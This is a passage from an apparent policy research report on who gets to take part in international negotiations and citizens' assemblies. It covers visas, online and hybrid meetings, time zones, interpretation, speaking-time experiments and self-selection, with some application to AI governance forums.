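The effects of possible remedies have rarely been measured, though some would be cheap to test. Special visa procedures are the most promising remedy, and IIED could test them with records it probably already has. It supports its negotiators at two or more sessions, so the same person may apply for a visa both to a summit host that has a fast-track procedure and to Germany, which has none. Comparing refusal rates for the two sets of applications would largely control for applicants' nationality, wealth and job.

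Early letters should reduce late visa decisions but can't prevent many refusals, and they help only people who hear about the meeting early. Giving the host government a full list of participants might also speed up decisions, as Canadian officials suggested in 2018. But an activist from a repressive state may have good reason to stay at home rather than appear on a list of names and passport numbers that passes between governments.

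Holding a meeting at several sites, or in a different city each time, helps most when the hosts exclude different people. Geneva and New York exclude many of the same people, since applicants from Bangladesh, Senegal and Nigeria have high visa refusal rates for both Switzerland and the United States. A host in Africa or Latin America would probably exclude fewer of them.

Any host city will still keep some people away. Sydney is a long flight from almost everywhere, and WO=MEN describes the United States as virtually inaccessible to trans and non-binary people. Some countries with generous visa rules imprison gay people or critics of the government. Organisers can ask everyone who registered but didn't attend what stopped them, and consider the answers when choosing the next city.

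## Do online meetings widen participation or only attendance?

When the pandemic stopped most international travel in 2020, organisations moved their meetings online, and participants from every country no longer needed a visa, an air fare or a hotel room. No government had chosen the change to suit itself, so comparing meetings before and after it is a fairly good way to find out what remote access does.

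The most careful comparison concerns the IPCC. After scientists draft a report, governments approve its summary line by line. In 2013 and 2014 they did this in person for all four parts of a report: three by working groups, on climate science, impacts and ways to cut emissions, and a synthesis of the three. In the next cycle, they approved the working-group summaries online in 2021 and 2022, but met in person for the synthesis in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023.

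### Subtracting the growth that would have happened anyway

Delegations might have grown between the two cycles even without video calls, because the Paris Agreement and worsening climate damage had raised interest in the subject. Bayer and colleagues therefore used the synthesis sessions as a baseline. These were held in person in both cycles, so the meeting format can't explain any growth in their delegations.

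In their invented example, a country sends three delegates to a working-group session in the first cycle and six to the online one in the second, a gain of three. Its synthesis delegation grows from one to three, a gain of two with no change of format. They therefore attribute only one extra delegate to the online format: (6 − 3) − (3 − 1) = 1.

In the real data, the average working-group delegation grew from about 1.4 people to 3.2, counting absent countries as zero, while synthesis delegations grew by 0.2. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves an effect of about 1.5 delegates per country, ranging from 1.2 for the working group on climate science to 2.0 for the one on cutting emissions. The margin of error is wide, at roughly one delegate either way. The text of an October 2023 preprint by Bayer and colleagues gives a range of 1.9 to 2.7, but its table has the lower figures they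 later published.

The method assumes that growing interest would have added as many people to a working-group session as to a synthesis session, an assumption nobody can check. Host countries also distort the figures a little. Japan had 53 delegates when it hosted the 2014 session in Yokohama and 17 at the online session that followed, so the estimate for that working group is probably too low. A bigger problem is that the data come from participant lists. Adding a name to the list for a video call takes little effort, and some of the extra delegates may have listened for an hour and left.

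Most of the newcomers joined delegations that would have existed anyway. Of the 156 countries that attended a working-group session in either cycle, 25 attended only online, including small island states such as Samoa and Vanuatu. But 31 attended only in person, so the number of countries fell from 131 to 125. Across all sessions, including the one in Interlaken, Switzerland, the number rose from 134 to 147. By these counts, 22 countries sent someone to Interlaken after missing every online session.

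It isn't clear why officials who skip a meeting held online would travel a long way to attend one in person. Poor internet connections may be part of the reason. The IPCC's trust fund pays for one delegate from a developing country to attend in person, and officials may also be more likely to set aside time for a paid trip than for a video call.

The online format didn't reduce rich countries' advantage in absolute numbers either. Canada's average delegation grew by almost 20 people and the American one by 19. Some middle-income countries also sent many more delegates. Malaysia went from one delegate to 15, and Argentina from one to about 14.

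### Who spoke, and at what time of night

India, Saudi Arabia and the United States together made about a third of all interventions at each of the online sessions (32%, 31% and 35%), although Saudi Arabia had only seven delegates at one of them. Malaysia, Argentina, Indonesia, Turkey and Vanuatu had sizeable teams but rarely spoke.

This doesn't show that going online made speaking less equal, because Bayer and colleagues counted interventions only for the online cycle. The same three countries may have dominated just as much in person. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, their source for the online sessions, also covers earlier ones, so someone could make the comparison. So far, the IPCC study shows how the online format affected attendance, but not how it affected engagement overall.

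Time zones are one obstacle to engagement in online meetings. Bayer and colleagues converted the timetables of two online sessions into local time in each country's capital and calculated how much of the negotiation fell outside 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. For Vanuatu, only eight of the 106 hours of the February 2022 session fell within office hours. Samoa, Kiribati, Australia, Japan and South Korea had similarly bad schedules, and Latin American countries worked outside office hours at least half the time.

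They then tested whether countries with more delegates spoke more. For countries close to European time, they did. The link weakened as more of the session fell outside local office hours, and for the most distant countries it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This happened even though the IPCC had tried to account for time zones when it set the schedule.

Tired delegates are an obvious explanation, but there are others. Countries that expected bad hours may have registered more people so that they could work in shifts, in which case a team of eight would have only two or three people awake at a time. Several of the most distant countries are tiny states with few climate scientists, and their delegates might have said little at any hour. The measure also treats a session at 6 p.m. like one at 3 a.m., which probably blurs the effect. The hours very likely had some effect,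 but the study can't show how many interventions they prevented.

### What happened at scientific conferences

Gains were larger at academic conferences. The AI conference ICLR and the meetings of the American Astronomical Society and the North American Membrane Society, which studies filtration, all drew larger and more varied audiences online in 2020 than in previous years. Total attendance at the three was 40% to 120% above earlier averages, and the number of women rose by 60% to 260%. A trip to one of the earlier meetings had cost an African participant, on average, 80% to 250% of a year's income per person in their country, compared with about 3% for an American.

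These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, so they include whatever growth would have happened anyway, which was probably considerable in AI. The membrane conference offers a tighter comparison because it went online after its call for papers had opened. Women wrote 26% of the abstracts submitted before the move was announced and 37% of those submitted afterwards. Late submitters may differ from early ones in other ways, but the gap is large for a single conference in a single year.

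The timetable also affected who attended. The membrane society held its talks live during daytime in America. Attendance from Europe doubled, while attendance from Asia, where the talks took place around midnight or later, fell by 62%. ICLR recorded most of its talks in advance and held a few live question sessions, and its attendance rose in every region.

Cost and time can keep people away from nearby conferences as well as distant ones. An annual meeting on agriculture, nutrition and health that normally alternates between Africa and Asia drew more people from low- and middle-income countries when it went online in 2020 and 2021, according to *'Going virtual' sees international conference cut carbon emissions by 425 tons* (2022). Moving a meeting to a poorer region, the remedy many organisers prefer, evidently still leaves out some people there who want to attend.

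Conferences consist mainly of talks, and a recorded talk is nearly as good as a live one, but negotiators have to react to what other people say. The conference figures are therefore better evidence about public lectures and training on AI governance than about treaty negotiations.

### What remote participants miss

In a survey of membrane researchers, 96% preferred to meet other people in person, though many liked watching talks online. Meeting in person matters more in negotiations, because delegates settle many disputes in corridors and over coffee. Nurul Quadir, a negotiator from Bangladesh, told the NZ Herald that the least developed countries normally meet every morning to discuss the previous night's talks, split up to cover different rooms and gather again at noon. He couldn't imagine how they would do this online. Losing this coordination is serious for a small delegation, because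 sharing the work with allies is its main way of following parallel meetings.

Online meetings also have technical problems, which about a third of participants named as the main cause of bad experiences in a survey for the UN Office at Geneva's *Review of expanded meeting modalities at the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2023). Some complained that remote delegates read out a statement and left without listening to the replies, or followed several meetings at once. Delegates who fly to Geneva for a week are away from their ordinary work, but those who join from their ministry can still be called into other meetings.

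Survey participants were split almost evenly over whether the quality of interaction was higher, lower or about the same online. Only 165 people answered, and those who had given up on remote meetings were probably less likely to respond.

More than 280 people attended at least part of the IPCC's first online meeting of report authors, in April 2020, according to KPBS (2020). But the IPCC (2020) acknowledged in its evaluation that the organisers had scaled back the meeting's activities and ambition, so the high turnout doesn't show that the online format could handle a full negotiation.

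In-person meetings can also exclude small delegations. When an IPCC session in Hangzhou ran past its scheduled end in early 2025, many of the smallest delegations, mostly from small islands and the least developed countries, were absent for the final decisions, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline* (2025). An online link that let them speak during those last hours would have been useful even to delegates who much prefer to attend in person.

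### Hybrid meetings and the right to speak

In a *hybrid meeting*, which some people attend in person and others online, the remote participants often have fewer rights, although the format could in principle combine the advantages of both. The UN Office at Geneva found that some organisers let people connect from anywhere but required them to be in the room to speak or vote. Managing two lists of speakers is difficult, and nobody has settled how to run a secret ballot when some voters are online.

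A rule for interpreted meetings in Geneva also discourages organisers from giving remote participants much time to speak. If remote speakers talk for more than 30 minutes in total, the meeting is limited to two hours instead of three. Some organisers avoided the hybrid format for this reason.

Remote attendees could mostly only watch the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. The programme listed the plenaries and thematic discussions on UN Web TV, a livestream where viewers can't ask for the floor. Ten side events were on Zoom, where people could at least in principle have spoken. The opening ceremony began at 8.30 a.m. in Geneva, which was 9.30 a.m. in Nairobi but half past midnight in San Salvador, the capital of one co-chair's country. The digital-rights lawyer who couldn't get a visa could have sent written comments months earlier and watched ministers discuss her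 subject, but she couldn't have replied to the ministers.

Remote access also serves people who are already nearby. Of the 49,641 remote participants that the UN Office at Geneva counted at interpreted meetings in the first nine months of 2023, 44% connected from within Switzerland. Many were presumably diplomats covering several meetings from their desks. This helps small missions, as they said in the review, but a count of remote participants therefore overstates how many people avoided a long journey.

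A remote option can even prevent someone from attending in person. Many delegations told the reviewers that it had become harder to get permission to travel once remote access was common. Given a free link and a $2,000 flight, a finance ministry chooses the link. If remote attendees have no right to speak, the country can then follow the meeting but no longer contribute to it.

### Remote access during the UN's budget crisis

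The UN Office at Geneva started charging organisers for hybrid services in 2022, when 60% of its meetings in the city were hybrid. The share fell to 39% in the first eight months of 2023, which the office attributes to the charges. In its survey, 60% of respondents said they couldn't cover such costs from their budgets over the next two years.

Hybrid meetings cost little compared with travel. At 2023 prices, a three-hour hybrid meeting with interpretation cost an organiser $1,586, while a flight to Geneva and one day's allowance cost about $2,317. One avoided trip would save enough to cover the meeting, but the participant's employer gets that saving, while the organiser pays for the meeting. The same review put the total saving on travel in 2022 at $277 million, but this assumes that every remote participant from abroad would otherwise have flown in, when surely most would not have.

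Regular hybrid meetings also need the General Assembly's permission, which it has not given. In the joint letter *300 NGOs urge UN to ensure defenders can continue to participate online* (Human Rights House Foundation), campaigners regretted that the Assembly's budget committee had provided no mandate for 2024. In April 2024, the Human Rights Council asked the Assembly to authorise remote participation in all its meetings, according to CIVICUS's *55th Regular Session of the Human Rights Council*.

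In May 2024 the Council's bureau announced that states wanting hybrid informal negotiations on a draft resolution would have to pay for the video link. Very few of these negotiations were available online that year, according to ISHR's *Civil society participation during informal consultations on resolutions throughout 2025* (2025), a letter from 64 organisations. Governments work out the text in informal negotiations, so outside comments have the best chance of changing it at that stage.

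Cost alone doesn't explain well why governments let remote access lapse. A three-hour meeting on Webex, the cheaper platform, cost about $345 in 2023, which almost any government sponsoring a resolution could afford. Some states object to remote meetings in principle. In September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Conferences for 2025* (2025), one government representative said that videoconferencing should not be "expanded blindly" and that official meetings should be held in person unless member states decided otherwise. Another wanted to learn from the pandemic before deciding. Governments that dislike hearing from campaigners have a further reason to let remote access lapse, and they can use a budget crisis as a respectable excuse.

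The crisis has also pushed some people online who would rather have travelled, and remote access that replaces a travel budget does not widen participation. ISHR's *UN financial crisis* records that the chairs of UN human rights committees briefed the General Assembly remotely in 2025 because there was too little money for travel. The UN also held an expert workshop on abusive lawsuits online, without interpretation or provision for disabled participants.

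In 2026, CIVICUS's *Civil society participation* reported that campaigners were again asking states to keep informal negotiations hybrid. ISHR's *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis* reports that governments have since eased the UN's cash shortage by suspending a rule that made it return unspent money to them, but that the United States still owes a large part of its dues. The reform does not reserve any money for video links.

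### Rotating hours and written rounds

Rotating a meeting's hours from day to day would spread the night sessions more evenly among countries. If the IPCC had spread its 106 hours evenly around the clock, every country would have had about 35 of them between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. local time, over four times as many as Vanuatu got. Every country's delegates, including the Europeans who run much of the session, would also have spent two-thirds of it outside office hours. That would be fairer, but it could produce a worse text unless the organisers also cut the number of live hours.

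Nobody seems to have compared rotating meeting times with a fixed schedule. The IPCC's attempt to accommodate time zones comes closest, but it had no comparison session. A body that meets online several times a year could, at very little cost, alternate between two timetables and count who speaks under each.

UN Geneva's savings measures make such an experiment difficult there. Meetings with conference services have to fit between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. or 3 p.m. and 6 p.m., according to *Public Announcement from the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2025). During Geneva's summer, that is 7 to 10 p.m. and midnight to 3 a.m. in Vanuatu. One participant in UN meetings from nine time zones away told the Geneva reviewers about having to be awake from 1 a.m. while those in Geneva kept comfortable hours.

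Written rounds don't require participants to meet at the same time. ICLR's recorded talks suggest that letting people choose their own hours widens attendance, but there is no similar test for negotiations. In food standards work, some countries complained that committees ignored written comments when nobody was present to defend them, so a written round would probably need a rule that the chair answers each proposal before the text moves to the next stage.

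Bayer and colleagues suggest online preparatory sessions and hybrid meetings in which experts at home support a small team in the room. This hasn't been tested either, but it is the only arrangement in which a distant time zone could help. A draft issued in Geneva at 6 p.m. reaches Vanuatu in the middle of the night, so officials there could spend a full working day on it and send comments before the negotiators in Geneva resume at 10 a.m.

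## How do language and speaking rules decide who is heard?

Delegates who are able to attend and speak may still struggle to follow a negotiation when it moves from the plenary hall to a smaller room. The UN has six official languages, and interpreters normally cover them in plenaries. But UNfairplay's *Levelling the Playing Field* (2011) reports that many break-out groups and closed meetings at the climate talks had no interpreters, and that negotiators usually edited drafts in English. UNfairplay, a group of young volunteers who helped small delegations, had surveyed 39 delegates at the talks.

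French versions of drafts and proposals came later than the English ones. Paul Abiziou Tchinguilou, an agronomist who negotiated for Togo in Cancún in 2010, told UNfairplay that French speakers could not understand the legal difference between "should" and "shall". That difference also matters in AI standards.

UNfairplay found that some delegates seemed unwilling to admit language difficulties even while they struggled with the survey question, so it is hard to say how many delegates have them. A Nigerian delegate said that language did not affect his own delegation but that he saw it affect others. Another delegate, who stayed anonymous, thought that some African delegates understood only about 60% of what people said, though this figure is an impression.

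*A study of LDC capacity at the UNFCCC* (Andrei, Tenzing and colleagues, 2016) collected 32 responses from officials in 24 of the 48 least developed countries. About two-thirds named a lack of technical knowledge and language skills as a barrier to turning the climate talks' decisions into national plans. The question combined the two, so the share for language alone is unknown. The smallest delegations were less likely to respond, and they probably have the fewest people who can translate.

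Some of the officials doubted that translation would solve the problem. One said the harder part was understanding the reasoning behind a text. Another wanted to spend the money on improving negotiators' English instead. Better English would help in corridor conversations and drafting groups, where translated documents are little use. But it takes years to acquire, and a government that sends different people each time loses much of the benefit.

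### One draft, overnight

Andrei and colleagues point out that even delegates who read English well may have to translate for a lead negotiator or a ministry at home. The ministry can't approve a position on a text it can't read. Translating is a lot of work for a small team, and of the 23 countries that answered a question about the working sessions between summits, 16 usually sent three people or fewer.

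Suppose a chair issues a 6,000-word draft at 11 p.m. and the group meets again at 9 a.m. If neither member of a two-person delegation sleeps, they have 20 working hours between them. Reading the draft and preparing a reply takes four of those hours, and a rough translation, at 500 words an hour, takes another 12. These figures are assumptions, and a professional translator would want far longer.

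| How the two delegates handle the draft | Hours spent translating or checking | Hours left for each delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry works in English | 0 | 8 |
| Translate everything | 12 | 2 |
| Translate only the disputed quarter | 3 | 6½ |
| AI translates everything, delegates check the disputed quarter | 1½ | 7¼ |

Translating everything leaves each delegate two hours to sleep, eat and talk to allies. The ministry also gets the full text shortly before the meeting resumes, so it has little time to respond. Translating only the disputed passages is much quicker, but the delegates have to know which passages matter, and a change that looks like a minor edit can be the important one. A delegation of 20 can assign two people to the work while the others sleep.

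AI translation could save most of this time, if delegates can trust it. An average error rate wouldn't show whether they can, because an awkward sentence does little harm, but translating "shall" as "should" can reverse a country's view of a clause. A useful trial would translate past drafts into each language that delegates' ministries use and count how often officials mistook an obligation for a recommendation. Live speech is harder to translate because people talk over each other and have different accents. One delegate told UNfairplay that the range of accents made English difficult to follow even for English speakers.

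UNfairplay proposed two cheaper remedies. A screen showing the text under discussion lets people read what they may have misheard, and a transcript lets them check it later. Some meetings already had screens. The climate talks offered webcasts but no public transcripts, and only 45% of the delegates UNfairplay asked used the webcasts. Several had connections that were too slow, and others had no time to search hours of video. The automatic transcripts from the UN's AI Dialogue improve on this, at least for people who understand written English better than spoken English.

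### Fewer interpreters

The UN's cash crisis has reduced its language services. By early 2025 the UN Office at Geneva could no longer hire outside interpreters, which left gaps in language coverage and ended international sign language at many meetings, according to Slator's *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility*. The UN's committee on disability rights was among the bodies that lost sign language and captioning, ISHR reports. UN Geneva also warned that it would struggle to issue documents in all the required languages by the usual deadline of six weeks before a meeting.

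In February 2026 the UN human rights office told governments it would have to cut interpretation drastically, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Financial Crisis Threatens to Halt Human Rights Work* (2026). The mid-2026 financial reform may not bring the interpreters back soon, because it is only a four-year trial. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026), also expects the shortage to last until the two largest contributors pay in full and on time.

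The UN in New York, where the AI Dialogue meets next, has also made cuts. Ynet's *Impoverished UN moves to 'austerity measures' after Trump turns of cash tap* describes a letter listing fewer meetings with interpretation, less translation and no meetings after 6 p.m. Finishing early should help small delegations, which suffer most from night sessions. But if governments still disagree at six, they may continue informally in English, and delegates who need an interpreter could miss the talks that settle the text. Counting speakers by language before and after the cuts would show how many stopped speaking.

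### Who talks in a group of five

Even people who share a language and sit at the same table don't speak equally. The best experimental evidence concerns women and men in the United States. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker recruited 470 students and local residents at two sites and put them in 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned how many women each group had, from none to five, and whether it would decide by majority or unanimous vote.

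Each group had to agree on how to redistribute money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. The groups talked for about 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track, so they could measure speaking time to the second. If everyone in a group spoke equally, each person would speak for 20% of the time.

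| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimous rule: average woman | Unanimous rule: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman in a group of five spoke for a little over three minutes of an average discussion, while each of the four men spoke for nearly five and a half. Even when women held three seats, they had slightly less than half of the speaking time, and they reached equality only with four.

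Requiring a unanimous vote helped both women and men when they were outnumbered. A lone man in a group under this rule took 29% of the speaking time. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that the rule makes every member's agreement necessary, so the group expects to hear from everyone. In their account, this let outnumbered women reach an equal share of the speaking time and outnumbered men take more than an equal share.

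Each combination in the table rests on only six to ten groups, so the result for any one combination is uncertain. The majority-rule groups with three women did not fit the researchers' prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be noise. The broader pattern, that the effect of adding women depends on the voting rule, remained when they controlled for members' views on redistribution and when they allowed for the possibility that women stayed quiet because the group already agreed with them.

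After the vote, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Where women were outnumbered, they held just under 30% of the seats, and a woman was named most often in 25% of the groups that had to decide unanimously but 13% of the majority-rule groups. No lone woman in a majority-rule group was named most often. Where women outnumbered men, they held about 70% of the seats, and a woman was named most often in 53% of the unanimous-rule groups and 73% of the majority-rule groups.

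Speaking time accounted for about 59% of the effect of the group's make-up and voting rule on this gap in perceived influence. That estimate is weaker than the rest because the researchers assigned the voting rule at random but not how much each person spoke. People may talk more because the others already respect them.

How other group members reacted when women spoke also mattered. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when women were few and groups decided by majority rule, the interruptions women met in the experiment were on balance negative. Both the women themselves and others then saw these women as less influential. Further work on the experiment found that groups were more generous to the poor where women had more authority, so unequal speech may well have affected what the groups decided.

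All the participants were white, non-Hispanic strangers with no instructions from anyone. They were much more like members of a citizens' assembly around a table than like diplomats, who may stay silent on their government's instructions.

### Speaking without getting an answer

India's constitution gives every village a *gram sabha*, a meeting at least twice a year where residents can question their elected council and local officials about public services. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2019) used language-processing software to analyse transcripts of these meetings. Women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant response from officials.

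The same researchers had already evaluated an attempt to change this in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. The state's Pudhu Vaazhvu Project organised women into self-help groups that gave them access to credit and job training, and linked the groups to the village council. In *Unheard Voices*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2017) compared assemblies in villages with the project to assemblies in similar villages without it. The project nearly doubled the number of women who attended, and women spoke for longer and almost 45% more often. Yet they were no more likely than women in the other villages to steer the discussion or to get a relevant response from an official.

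These are large gains in attendance and engagement, but there is no sign of a gain in influence. If the 45% refers to all the times women spoke at a meeting, it is smaller than the rise in attendance, so the average woman present would have spoken less often than before. The state did not choose the villages at random, and matching can account only for differences the researchers could observe. But they counted attendance from rosters and speech from transcripts, which is more reliable than asking people. In a separate survey of the same villages, women reported higher attendance than the rosters showed.

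The project also shifted discussion towards its own activities and away from topics that villagers had raised themselves. Parthasarathy and colleagues warn that this could crowd out other local issues. An organiser who recruits and trains participants may therefore record more speech from them, some of it reflecting the organiser's own priorities.

India reserves some village presidencies for women. The 2019 article found that these quotas made officials and others more likely to heed female citizens, but the earlier evaluation found that having a woman president had no discernible effect on how many women attended, how often they spoke or for how long. Self-help groups, by contrast, did get more women to speak. Combining the two might achieve more than either alone, but that is a guess because the combination hasn't been tested.

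### Seating, voting and chairing

The organiser of a citizens' assembly can change the seating and the decision rule at no cost. An assembly of 20 women and 30 men might work at ten tables of five and decide by majority vote. If each table has two women, the American figures imply that women would have about 33% of the speaking time, although they are 40% of the members. Switching to unanimous decisions would raise this only to 35%. If the organiser instead seats four women at each of five tables and only men at the other five, women's share would rise to about 41%.

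The drawback of that last arrangement is that 25 of the 30 men would discuss the issue without hearing from any woman. The organiser could use it for an early round and then mix the tables. Women in the experiment talked longest in all-female groups, so an early round among others like them may help people work out what they think. It might also help speakers of a minority language, who could first discuss a proposal in their own language and then send someone to present it to the rest through an interpreter.

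Consensus, the usual rule in climate talks and standards committees, may not protect quiet members as unanimity did in the experiment. There, every member had to vote for the decision, whereas consensus usually treats silence as agreement, as at Codex. Asking each delegation in turn whether it agrees would come closer to the unanimity rule that worked for outnumbered women. At ten seconds each, this would take five minutes in a drafting group of 30 and about half an hour in a plenary of 190, so it suits the smaller groups where most of the text gets written.

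The experiment did not test facilitators. Assistants read out the instructions and then sat apart from the group. Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often try to get different views aired and pay less attention to whether everyone has had equal time. A facilitator who gets different views aired can still let one confident person present them all. Software could show each person's share of the speaking time and prompt whoever has said least. Organisers with many tables could assign a human facilitator to some, an automated one to others and none to the rest, then compare speaking shares.

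The same trial could test speaking order. In an open discussion, whoever speaks first can set the topic for everyone else. A fixed round at the start gives each person one turn before that happens. But it doesn't oblige anyone to respond, and in Tamil Nadu women still lacked a response. Requiring the chair to answer each proposal, spoken or written, before moving on would provide that response.

### What speaking time misses

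Negotiators may object that speaking time is a poor measure of influence, because a sentence as short as "We can't accept paragraph four" can stop an agreement. An experienced delegate may also settle a point beforehand and say nothing in the meeting. A long speech sometimes shows that the speaker has run out of better options.

The objection holds for comparisons between people who can all speak when they want to. A delegate who spoke for six minutes did not necessarily have twice the influence of one who spoke for three. The Tamil Nadu results also support the objection, since women there spoke more without gaining any measurable control over the agenda. For the same reason, the rise in women's share of statements at UN cybersecurity talks doesn't by itself show that anyone listened to them more.

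But short interventions work best for people whom others already take seriously. A large state that objects in three seconds will get a meeting with the chair. Lone women in majority-rule groups each had three minutes, enough to make a decisive point, but none was voted most influential. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that members of a disadvantaged group often have to make a point several times, through several people, before it counts. People with little time or support can't repeat their points in this way.

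Speaking time is therefore most useful as a warning. If delegates from one region, or participants who need an interpreter, hardly speak, the organiser should find out why. The next step is to record whether anyone replied to each proposal and whether the proposal reached the following draft. A researcher with transcripts could check this as easily for a three-second objection as for a ten-minute speech.

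## Who accepts an invitation to a citizens' assembly, and what changes that?

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of residents at random. Invitees don't need a visa, an institutional affiliation or a contact who knows about the event, but most still decline or never reply. Those who accept differ from those who don't, and this *self-selection* shapes who takes part, much as money and nationality do at international meetings.

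### From 8,000 letters to 37 seats

To recruit members, organisers normally contact a random sample of residents by post or phone. Interested people reply and give details such as their age and education. Organisers then draw the members by lot from this pool, usually with *selection quotas*, which set how many members must come from each demographic group.

For a climate assembly in the English city of Southampton in 2023, organisers sent 8,000 invitations, 201 people expressed interest and 37 became members, according to Participedia's *Southampton Citizens Climate Assembly* (2025). About 2.5% of the invitations led to a volunteer. The organisers had more than five volunteers for each seat, which gave them some choice in the final draw, but only among those 201 people.

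Even people who accept don't always come. The table gives acceptance and show-up rates for three well-known assemblies. The last column multiplies the two.

| Assembly | Invitees who agreed to attend | Selected people who turned up | Invitees who would attend if all who agreed got a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1000, Belgium | 3% | 70% | 2.1% |
| Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, British Columbia | 7% | 63% | 4.4% |
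| Civic Forum, Netherlands | 8% | 52% | 4.2% |

Of every 1,000 Belgians contacted for the G1000, 30 said yes and about 21 came. The event, held in Brussels in November 2011, was planned for 1,000 people, and 704 took part. Where a final draw excludes most volunteers, as in Southampton, a much smaller share of invitees attends.

These participation rates are hard to compare because organisers calculate them in different ways. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (Jacquet, 2017), for example, gives 6.2% for the Netherlands instead of 8%. It also cites rates as low as 1% for two American initiatives and as high as 30% for the Australian Citizens' Parliament. Eleven local citizens' juries in Spain averaged almost 30%.

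### Why people decline

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had declined an invitation to one of three Belgian assemblies. About 3% of those contacted had accepted in each case, although the assemblies differed. The G1000 was national and lasted a day, while a climate assembly in the province of Luxembourg took three weekends. Recruiters for the G1000 phoned people and called back those who hesitated, whereas the province sent an official letter.

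All three assemblies covered travel, food and hotel costs, organised childcare and offered lifts to people who could not travel alone. None paid members for their time. This support wasn't enough to persuade most people to accept, but it may have helped some, since nobody knows how many would have accepted without it.

The third assembly, the G100 in the town of Grez-Doiceau, had the most trouble recruiting. Volunteers phoned 115 randomly chosen numbers, and three of the people they called took part. The other 44 participants came through friends, family or advertisements, so the assembly was almost entirely self-selected even though recruitment started with a random draw.

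Jacquet identified six reasons for declining:

- People wanted to concentrate on their work and private lives.
- They did not feel competent to discuss politics.
- They disliked public meetings.
- They had something else on that day.
- They felt alienated from politics altogether.
- They thought the assembly would have no effect on political decisions.

A different date would help only with scheduling clashes, though pay might also sway some people who put work first. Interviews can't show how common each reason is, and people who agree to a long interview are probably less shy than the average person who declines. But Americans who said they weren't interested in such events chose similar reasons from a list. The most common were not knowing enough, being too busy, disliking conflict and expecting no binding decision.

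More systematic evidence comes from three communities in the Swiss canton of Glarus, where every citizen aged 16 or over can attend an assembly that decides local laws and budgets. Only 4% to 5% usually do. In 2020 researchers asked 2,710 eligible voters how often they had attended in the previous five years. Because these assemblies are open to all citizens and have real power, people may have different reasons for avoiding them than for declining a one-off invitation.

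Regular attenders in Glarus were older and more often male. They were also more likely to own their homes, belong to local associations, follow local politics and feel able to understand it. People who were uneasy about public speaking or conflict came less often. Trust in local government made no clear difference to attendance, so staying at home is not a reliable sign of distrust.

A university-level education did not predict attendance once the researchers accounted for these other traits. They suggest that educated people attend more because they feel more politically competent. If so, an organiser who balances an assembly by education may still get the most confident people at each level. The survey probably also missed many unconfident people, since only 30% of those who received it returned a valid answer.

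*Who Wants to Deliberate*, by Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, found that willingness to deliberate was more widespread than some scholars of American politics expected, and that people less likely to take part in party politics were the most interested. Those scholars had argued that most people dislike politics and would rather leave it to others. The study tested this with questions about hypothetical events and a real invitation to a discussion with a member of Congress.

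In a related survey of 404 Americans in 2008, 62% gave answers implying that they would be keener to get involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and only 8% that they would be less keen. The question is somewhat leading, because few people want to say that cleaner politics would put them off. But the result is consistent with Jacquet's interviews, in which some people said they stayed away because they expected to achieve nothing.

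### What people say would attract them

Researchers often study the design of assemblies with a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented assemblies whose features vary at random. In Glarus, each respondent saw two pairs of assemblies and picked the one they would rather attend from each pair. With enough choices, researchers can separate the effects of different features, such as a shorter meeting and a more important agenda.

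The Glarus researchers also split respondents by how likely they were to attend, based on their other answers. The table combines their results on payment and length with those of two other experiments, one that asked Americans about discussion events and one on participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money.

| Feature | Effect on people in general | Effect on politically disengaged people in Glarus |
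|---|---|---|
| Payment | $25 raised willingness in the US; a gift lowered it in Glarus | A gift lowered willingness |
| Length | One hour or one day made no difference in the US; longer meetings lowered willingness in Glarus and in the budgeting experiment | Longer meetings lowered willingness |
| Online format | No difference in the US; raised willingness in the budgeting experiment | Not tested |
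| Binding result | Raised willingness in the budgeting experiment | Not tested |

The results on payment conflict, but the offers were different. The Glarus researchers suggest that people there see attendance as a civic duty and dislike being materially rewarded for it. A voucher could well seem odd for an evening meeting that neighbours attend for nothing, while payment for three weekends of work may seem more like a wage. The Glarus result is therefore weak evidence against paying assembly members.

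Results on online meetings and binding decisions also depend on what researchers ask. In experiments in Finland and Germany, people preferred face-to-face meetings and assemblies that only advise. But the researchers asked which kind of process people favoured, not whether they would attend one. Someone could reasonably insist on a binding vote before agreeing to attend, yet not want an assembly of strangers to have that power.

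Disengaged people in Glarus were less willing to attend alone. Drinks and snacks after the meeting made them more willing to attend, but made no difference to engaged people. A lively debate that ended in agreement attracted both groups, though engaged people were also more comfortable with open conflict. These differences matter because a feature that attracts both groups equally raises attendance without changing the mix of people who attend.

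People invited by lot usually have to come without the friends who might have persuaded them to take part. Organisers could let each member bring a companion who listens but doesn't vote, or hold an informal meal before people have to commit. Neither idea seems to have had a proper trial. Weekday evenings were more popular than weekends in Glarus, whereas the assemblies in Southampton and Luxembourg met over three weekends. Evenings would probably suit a short process better than one that needs several full days.

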